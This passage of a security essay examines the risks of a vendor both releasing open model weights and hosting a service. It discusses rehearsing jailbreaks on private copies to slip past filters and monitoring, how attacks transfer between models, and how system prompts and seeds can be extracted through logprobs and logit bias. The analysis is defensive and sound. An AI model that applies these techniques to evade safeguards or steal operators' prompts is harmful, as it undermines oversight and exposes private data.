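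The competition gives a rough idea of how much a new model generation can reduce the success of existing attacks. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from all 13 models and tried them on Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked 45% of the time on the older model and 16% on the newer one. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because some attacks were chosen for having worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for having worked on Gemini 3 Pro.

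#### Hidden prompts and filters

A hidden system prompt changes the model's input, so testing on a private copy without that prompt is less realistic. An attacker who has recovered the prompt's meaning can make the tests more realistic, though small differences in wording may still affect the results.

Suppose the service adds a filter that blocks 95% of the inputs that would otherwise fool the model, whether or not the attacker rehearsed them. Rehearsed inputs then need 100 queries instead of five, and unrehearsed ones need 200,000 instead of 10,000. Both approaches take 20 times as many queries, but rehearsal still reduces the number by a factor of 2,000. To reduce that advantage, the service has to differ from the private copy in a way the attacker can't reproduce.

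Publishing the filter removes one such difference. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studied images altered so that a safety filter wrongly flags them as unsafe, which a competitor might use to disrupt a service. Images prepared on one filter worked on that same filter 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, but on other filters only 0.7% to 3.7%. An attacker would need one or two attempts if the service used the filter they had practised on, and between 27 and about 140 if it used another. The paper attributes the gap to differences in how the filters process images. Zingg and colleagues also cite some evidence that attacks on a model succeed more often when the attacker has access to its safeguards.

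#### Monitoring

Monitoring can limit how many inputs an attacker can send, though it doesn't make any particular input less likely to work. Tse and colleagues note that a company running a service can limit each customer's usage and close accounts that misuse it. These measures work much better against an attacker who needs 10,000 queries than against one who needs five.

### Does it have to be the vendor's own model?

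A vendor's release adds to the risk only if its model is more useful for preparing attacks than the open models already available. Zingg and colleagues report that successful white-box attacks can carry over to other models, sometimes even unrelated ones. If they usually did, withholding one model's weights would make little difference.

In two recent papers, attacks prepared without the target's weights still worked on the target. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) altered images using publicly available models and found that closed commercial services misread them. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) searched for inputs that make reasoning models produce far more text than necessary, which raises the cost of serving them. Searching on a small open model instead of the target greatly reduced the cost of the attack, and the inputs still worked on all four target models. They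 were less effective than inputs found by searching on the target directly, which suggests that an attacker would benefit from an exact copy.

Attacks transferred between models much less evenly in the competition. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On more vulnerable models, 25% to 64% of them worked. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. An easily fooled open model may be poor practice for attacking a well-defended service. If this pattern holds elsewhere, releasing a well-defended model would give attackers better practice material. Contestants could reuse ideas across models, which may have inflated these figures. They also worked through the competition's website, not on private copies.

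#### From a release to the vendor's own service

The most relevant figure would be how often inputs prepared on a vendor's released weights also work on that vendor's live service. We found no published measurement of this. The closest test we found is in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), which took prompts that had worked on open models, including Google's Gemma 3, and tried them on closed models, including Google's Gemini 2.5.

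DeepSeek has published a related comparison, between one of its released models on its own and the same model behind the filter of its official service. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the filter checks each user message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a list of safety rules, and uses the verdict to decide whether to withdraw the reply. DeepSeek combined 2,232 jailbreaking templates with questions from its own safety tests and measured how often the answers were unsafe:

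| Model | Unsafe answers without the filter | Unsafe answers with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.4% | 2.3% |

If every prompt that got an unsafe answer past the filter had also worked without it, then about one in 20 of the prompts that worked on unfiltered R1 also worked with the filter on. For V3, it was about one in 16. At those rates, an attacker would need 16 to 20 queries on average, which is still very few.

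This is only a rough guide. The templates were fixed in advance, and nobody adjusted them to get past the filter. DeepSeek has published both the reviewing model's instructions and its weights, so an attacker could rehearse against much of the filter, and the true rate for a determined attacker might be higher. DeepSeek also ran the test itself in 2025, and its present service may have different protections.

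Zingg and colleagues say that researchers still need to quantify how much open weights increase security risks. To measure this for rehearsal, researchers would prepare inputs on a vendor's released model and on an unrelated open model, then compare how often each set works on the vendor's service. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to think that a vendor's own release helps attackers, but not to estimate how much.

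Text can also go the other way, when a developer trains a released model on another service's outputs. Zingg and colleagues note that the released model can inherit traits from the service's model.

### Fixing the service and fixing the copies

A vendor that learns of a weakness may be able to add a filter rule or change a system prompt within a day, and every user of the service gets the fix at once. Released copies are much harder to fix. Tse and colleagues point out that an update to released weights helps only where the people running the model choose to install it. An attacker has no reason to do so. Zingg and colleagues add that there is no established way to send such updates, and that a fix may not work on a copy that someone has already modified.

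The weights are also difficult to repair. Fixing ordinary software may involve changing a few lines of code, but nobody can identify the few numbers in a language model that cause a particular failure. A developer can fine-tune the model to behave differently or try to make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Zingg and colleagues report that these methods are unreliable and sometimes only make the weakness harder to detect. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods. According to Zingg and colleagues, the only sure way to remove a weakness is to retrain the model from scratch, and even then it can produce unsafe text.

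Fixing only the service still helps against an attacker with paired access, though, because it lowers the carry-over rate. The attacker's copy keeps the old weakness, so some inputs that work on the copy will no longer work on the service, and the attacker can find that out only by sending them. If the vendor later publishes the corrected weights, the attacker can again test inputs on an accurate copy and can also compare the two versions to see what changed.

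Responding quickly helps the vendor less if the attacker has found several different weaknesses in private. The vendor can see only the ones the attacker uses on the service, and a narrow fix for one may leave the rest open. An attack that needs to succeed only once may also be over before the vendor notices it.

### Finding the faults first

Defenders can use the same copy. A vendor has its model before anyone else does and can run as many private trials as it can afford. After the release, outside researchers can run trials too, without asking permission or worrying that the vendor will close their accounts. Tse and colleagues argue that this makes security testing more realistic, because testers can use the same public tools as attackers. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models comes from studying open-weight ones, and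 that researchers have applied the lessons to closed models too.

Defensive testing lowers the carry-over rate if the vendor acts on it. Suppose defenders find 90% of the weaknesses that an attacker would find on a private copy, and the vendor fixes them only on the service. An attacker who previously needed five queries would then need about 50. The benefit depends on defenders looking in the same places as attackers. Tse and colleagues also caution that outside scrutiny helps only if people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

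Releasing a model in stages can give defenders a head start. Tse and colleagues describe the August 2026 release of GLM-5.3 by Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework. Selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions before Z.AI widened access, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with the attacks they find. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks that had worked on its own models, and published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model they tested. Other researchers can study these 95 with little risk to the closed services, though the attacks presumably still work on existing copies of Qwen.

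Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours attackers, because models are hard to patch, people who misuse them don't want the patches, and attackers may be willing to spend more on computing. The first two reasons apply mainly to private copies. A vendor can change its own service whether or not attackers want it to, so it has a better chance of keeping up there. Other companies that run the released model for their own customers are in a weaker position, because they get the vendor's fix only if they install it.

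## What a vendor can change, and what each change costs

A vendor can't recall published weights, so it has to protect its remaining secrets by changing the service or by taking more care before the next release. The table sorts the options by the secret they protect.

| Secret | What exposes it | Measure | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and private data in a system prompt | Direct requests, prompt inversion | Keep them out of the prompt | Software to fetch data when needed | Strong by logic, since a model can't repeat text it never received |
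| Wording of a system prompt | Logprobs, adjustable token scores | Return fewer logprobs, remove the logit bias setting | Customers lose a cheap way to notice changes | Tested on small models |
| Random seed | Short seeds, weak generators | Cryptographic generator with a 256-bit seed | Under 0.3% more time per image | Cost measured, security rests on established cryptography |
| Hints about training data | Odd strings in the tokenizer | Remove them before training | Less compatibility with earlier models | Indirect, from one researcher's work on gpt-oss |
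| Gaps in the safety filter | A published copy of the filter | Run a different filter on the service | A second filter to build and maintain | Indirect, from tests on image filters |
| Records used in an update | Comparing two versions | Differentially private training | Slower training, usually a less accurate model | Mathematical guarantee, with limits |
| Prompts behind old replies | A later release of the weights | Review and warn before release | Staff time, perhaps a delay | Inferred from how likelihood scoring works |

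### Passwords, odd tokens and filters

An operator building a shop's chatbot can keep the database password in its own software rather than in the system prompt. The software looks up orders and gives the model only the one the user asked about, so no attack on the model can recover the password. The software still has to check who is asking, because the model may repeat whatever it receives.

Odd strings are easiest to remove when the vendor is designing a new tokenizer. Each vocabulary entry has its own row of weights, so if the vendor deletes an entry after training, the model receives that phrase in smaller pieces, which it may read differently. A vendor that reuses an old vocabulary keeps its odd strings. Removing them adds little secrecy, since the gpt-oss tokens revealed little beyond some shared spam in the training data. Avoiding glitches like GPT-5's Malayalam answer to an Abkhaz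 word is probably a better reason to remove them.

Images prepared to trigger one safety filter rarely triggered another, so a vendor may be safer running a filter it hasn't published. But Tse and colleagues list releasing a safety classifier with the weights as an example of best practice, and note that such add-on safeguards give other developers a starting point. A vendor can publish one filter and run another, but then outsiders can't inspect the filter that protects the service's users, and the two may share weaknesses if the vendor trains them on the same examples.

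### Longer seeds and better generators

PyTorch's developers offer an extension for secure random numbers, but Mächtle and colleagues found in their image study that neither of its modes solves the problem of 32-bit seeds. One mode takes randomness from the operating system and doesn't accept a seed, but people need a seed to refine a picture over several attempts from the same starting noise. The other accepts a seed but feeds it to the old Mersenne Twister and encrypts the result, so an attacker still has only 2³² seeds to try.

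The researchers propose generating the noise with ChaCha20, a standard cipher that can also produce random numbers, and a 256-bit seed. This would make the noise step about eight times slower. That step takes only 0.005% of the total time with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.037% with the Turbo version, so a whole image would take at most about 0.26% longer.

The text study proposes no countermeasure, because the recipient is meant to find the seed. It lists faster searches for 64-bit seeds as future work, so a vendor shouldn't rely on seed length alone. Alich and colleagues recommend cryptographic generators wherever software needs randomness, since applications that looked harmless can turn out to need security. They report that their secure alternative has a negligible effect on AI workloads overall.

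Allowing long seeds doesn't protect a user who chooses an easily guessed number such as 42. The service could use a one-way function to combine the user's number with a secret key for that account, and use the result as the real seed. The user would still get the same output from 42 every time, but an outsider who tried 42 would get something else.

### Private data in an update

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model:

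P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

*M* is the training procedure, *D* and *D*′ are training sets that differ by one record, and *S* is any set of possible resulting models. Practical versions add a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was in the training data by at most e, or about 2.72. An attacker who was 50% sure that the record was included can become at most about 73% sure.

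Training achieves this by capping each record's influence at every step and adding noise, which makes training slower and usually makes the model less accurate. The guarantee also weakens when the same text appears in several records. "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in the newsgroup data described earlier. If those were six separate records, the limit on the odds would rise from 2.72 to e⁶, or about 400.

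Differential privacy also doesn't hide an update's subject. A model trained with it on thousands of hockey messages will still learn a lot about hockey. And if an older public model was trained on someone's data without differential privacy, using it in later models can't protect that person after the vendor deletes their data, because the old weights still contain traces of it.

### Replies saved before a release

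Before publishing the weights of a model already in service, a vendor can test how much its old replies would reveal. It could take replies that users have posted publicly, score each under the true system prompt and under plausible rivals, and check how clearly the scores distinguish the true one. This takes fairly little compute, since Karvonen and colleagues note that a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text. But the vendor would have to read its customers' prompts, and may need their permission to do so.

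More simply, the vendor can tell operators in advance that it will release the weights, so they can replace any credentials in their prompts before release day. The saved replies remain exposed, though. The vendor can also train the model further and publish only the new version, as Mistral did with Large 4. This makes old replies harder to score, but it also prevents honest customers from using the release to check exactly what the preview was running.

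In a staged release, outsiders can save replies before the weights are available and score them later. For models of intermediate risk, one option Tse and colleagues list is to host the model through an API while the developer evaluates whether to release the weights. This gives testers more time, and it also lets outsiders collect more replies. That doesn't seem a good reason to skip the testing, but preview customers should know that the weights may be released later.

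### Why limiting logprobs is harder than it looks

Withholding logprobs makes exact prompt recovery much harder, but returning only one per token protects the prompt much less if callers can also adjust the tokens' scores. Even without logprobs, callers can measure the gap between two tokens' scores by searching for the adjustment that changes the output. Nazir and colleagues explain that subtracting this gap from the one logprob the service returns gives the other token's logprob, and that each extra query doubles the precision.

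A service that returns no logprobs still leaks information about token scores if it lets callers adjust them. In exact arithmetic, a caller could learn only the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, show that rounding reveals the scores themselves. The gap between neighbouring numbers that a computer can store doubles at each power of two, so whether a tiny adjustment has any effect depends on the size of the score. Under their assumptions, a caller who sees only the chosen token each time can recover the exact scores of a pair of tokens in at most 52 queries.

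Chen and Gong tested recovery on 11 public models. Separately, they extracted a small model's entire output layer, up to a change of coordinates, using only chosen tokens. Their proposed fix removed every rounding clue they had observed in controlled tests, and it didn't change the chosen token under the random adjustments they tried. With the fix, callers can still learn the differences between scores, so a vendor who wants to prevent that has to restrict the adjustments.

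A vendor could also round the logprobs it returns. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves about 100 possible values between 0 and −10, so each logprob could carry up to 6.6 bits of information. Twenty of them could carry as much as 130 bits per position, though the real figure would be lower because the values are related. In the earlier seed example, seeing only the chosen token gave about 0.8 bits. Rounding coarsely enough to hide much would make the logprobs of little use to customers.

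### The same data helps customers check the service

Customers have good reason to want logprobs, which can help them detect changes to a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) studies a cheap way to do this, in which the customer repeatedly sends the same short prompt and tracks the logprobs for a single output token. Fine-tuning or quantization typically changes all of a model's weights, so even one token's logprobs may reveal the change. On OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, 23% of reachable endpoints could return between 5 and 20 logprobs.

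This alarm is meant to catch changes such as an edited system prompt. If a customer can detect the edit from the logprobs, an attacker can use the same logprobs as evidence about what the new prompt contains.

Karvonen and colleagues ask hosts to adopt a common sampling method and let customers set the seed for each request. Without a shared seed, a checker needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect some faults, such as quantization. But anyone who learns the seed behind a published reply can use it to test guesses about the prompt.

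Letting customers check a service conflicts only partly with keeping prompts secret, because anyone who can do the check must already know the whole input, including the prompt. On a developer API, the customer normally writes everything the model reads, so the logprobs and seed can't expose a hidden prompt to that customer. A visitor to a chatbot website doesn't know the system prompt, so they couldn't recompute the probabilities even if they had the logprobs and seed. A vendor can therefore give logprobs and seeds to the developer who wrote the prompt, and the developer can withhold them from the chatbot's users.

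This separation fails when the vendor adds its own hidden text to API requests. It also doesn't protect private training, because a customer who knows the whole input can still compare the hosted model with the released one. In those cases the vendor has to choose, or find a way to prove what it runs without making the data public.

### Designs that reveal less

#### Revealing the seed afterwards

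A service could send each reply with a hash of the seed used to generate it. The hash is a short value that is easy to compute from the seed but infeasible to reverse. If the customer later doubts the reply, the service reveals the seed, and the customer checks it against the hash and uses it to regenerate the reply. Outsiders who see only the text learn nothing new.

Without the hash, a dishonest host could write a short reply with a cheap model and then search for a seed that makes the advertised model appear to have written it. If the reply has 50 tokens averaging 0.8 bits of surprisal under the advertised model, about one seed in 2⁴⁰ would fit, and the host would find one in under an hour at the speed of the text experiments. The search would be infeasible for a 200-token reply. Each reply also needs its own unpredictable seed, so that revealing one doesn't reveal the others.

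#### Showing the evidence only to an auditor

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way for an auditor to check a provider that keeps its model confidential:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model it claims to run.
2. With every reply, it sends a commitment to the token scores it computed. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, fixing the contents without showing them.
3. The auditor sends queries while posing as an ordinary customer, and reveals itself only after the reply arrives.
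4. The provider then has to produce a proof about how the committed scores compare with those of the claimed model.

The provider learns who the auditor is too late to give the auditor better treatment, and ordinary customers never see the scores. If a provider diverts one request in 100 to a cheaper model, and every audit of a diverted request exposes the diversion, 300 audits have a 95% chance of catching the provider.

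*VeriLLM* (2025) applies the same idea to a model spread over several computers. Each computer commits to its internal values, and a hash of all the commitments then determines which positions to check, so no operator can know in advance which ones will be checked. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the provider prove a sample of the model's layers, and covers models from GPT-2 up to 70 billion parameters. Both authors work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the protocol in its own product.

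#### What a proof costs

Proving an entire computation is still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23 days to prepare the commitments and 18 more to produce the proofs for a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a weaker check that doesn't prove the whole computation correct. It reports that the check adds 0.97% to the provider's work on a ten-second run of a Llama model of that size, and another 0.12% for the verifier, who doesn't need a GPU.

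Activation-DiFR also adds little overhead and doesn't need a shared seed, but offering it to the public looks risky when the system prompt is hidden. Its fingerprint is a set of weighted sums of the model's internal values. If the vendor sends 32 of these numbers, a prompt thief with the weights might learn about as much as from 32 logprobs. The vendor could instead send them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, along with the system prompt needed to check them. This would require the vendor to trust the auditor with its secrets and customers to rely on the auditor's verdict.

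### Should a vendor avoid doing both?

Since none of these measures is complete, one could argue that a vendor should choose between releasing a model and hosting it:

1. Someone with both the weights and a service's outputs can learn things that neither would reveal alone at a similar cost.
2. The vendor can't withdraw the weights, and its other protections are partial.
3. The vendor could serve customers by hosting without releasing, or support outside research by releasing without hosting.
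4. So it should do one or the other.

The problem with the third premise is that closing the vendor's service doesn't end paired access. Other companies can host the released model, as nine companies in the 2024 audit did with Llama, and an attacker can collect outputs from them. Closing the service would protect the vendor's own prompts and users, but users who moved to another host would face the same risk there.

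Keeping the weights private helps more, but closed services leak too, as output2prompt and the extraction of OpenAI models' last layers showed. Private weights mainly prevent seed recovery and the more exact kinds of prompt reconstruction, and those kinds of reconstruction work well only with logprobs. Seed recovery may not need the weights if an API returns enough probabilities. In their text study, Mächtle and colleagues list such an API as an alternative to a local copy.

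Customers would also lose a good deal if the vendor withheld the weights. Zingg and colleagues note that users of a closed model can make only black-box checks and must trust that the API serves the advertised model. Users of a released model can adapt it to their needs and keep running it on their own hardware if the vendor restricts access. Releasing without hosting also has a drawback, because customers without suitable machines would depend on third-party hosts, with the problems found in the Llama audit.

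How much this matters depends on how valuable the secrets are. Operators can treat system prompts as public, and a seed mainly helps an attacker get something else. Exposing users' private messages or the records in a private update is more serious, but the vendor can protect those while still releasing the weights and running the service.

The argument therefore doesn't support a general rule against releasing weights while running a public service. It is much stronger against publishing the exact weights of a model that operators chose for confidential work *because* it was closed. In that case the vendor owes those operators at least notice, and publishing a further-trained version instead may be worth the loss of verifiability. The general argument would be much stronger if an attack recovered valuable private data from a live commercial service and needed both the weights and access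 to the service to do it.

### What the open-weight risk framework covers

The framework by Tse and colleagues doesn't discuss releasing a model's weights while also running it as a public service. It mostly contrasts hosted models with released ones, and none of the misuse or accident risks it lists involves outsiders using released weights to analyse a service's replies. It leaves this out even though one co-author, Z.AI, offered GLM-5.3 through an API and published its weights.

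The omission is defensible in a document about biological weapons and cyberattacks, since a leaked system prompt is minor by comparison. The framework also has an obvious place to add the issue, because it tells developers to re-test the affected parts of a model whenever the "release mode" changes, and publishing the weights of a model already available through an API is such a change. The re-test could include an estimate of what outsiders could learn from the replies they have already saved.
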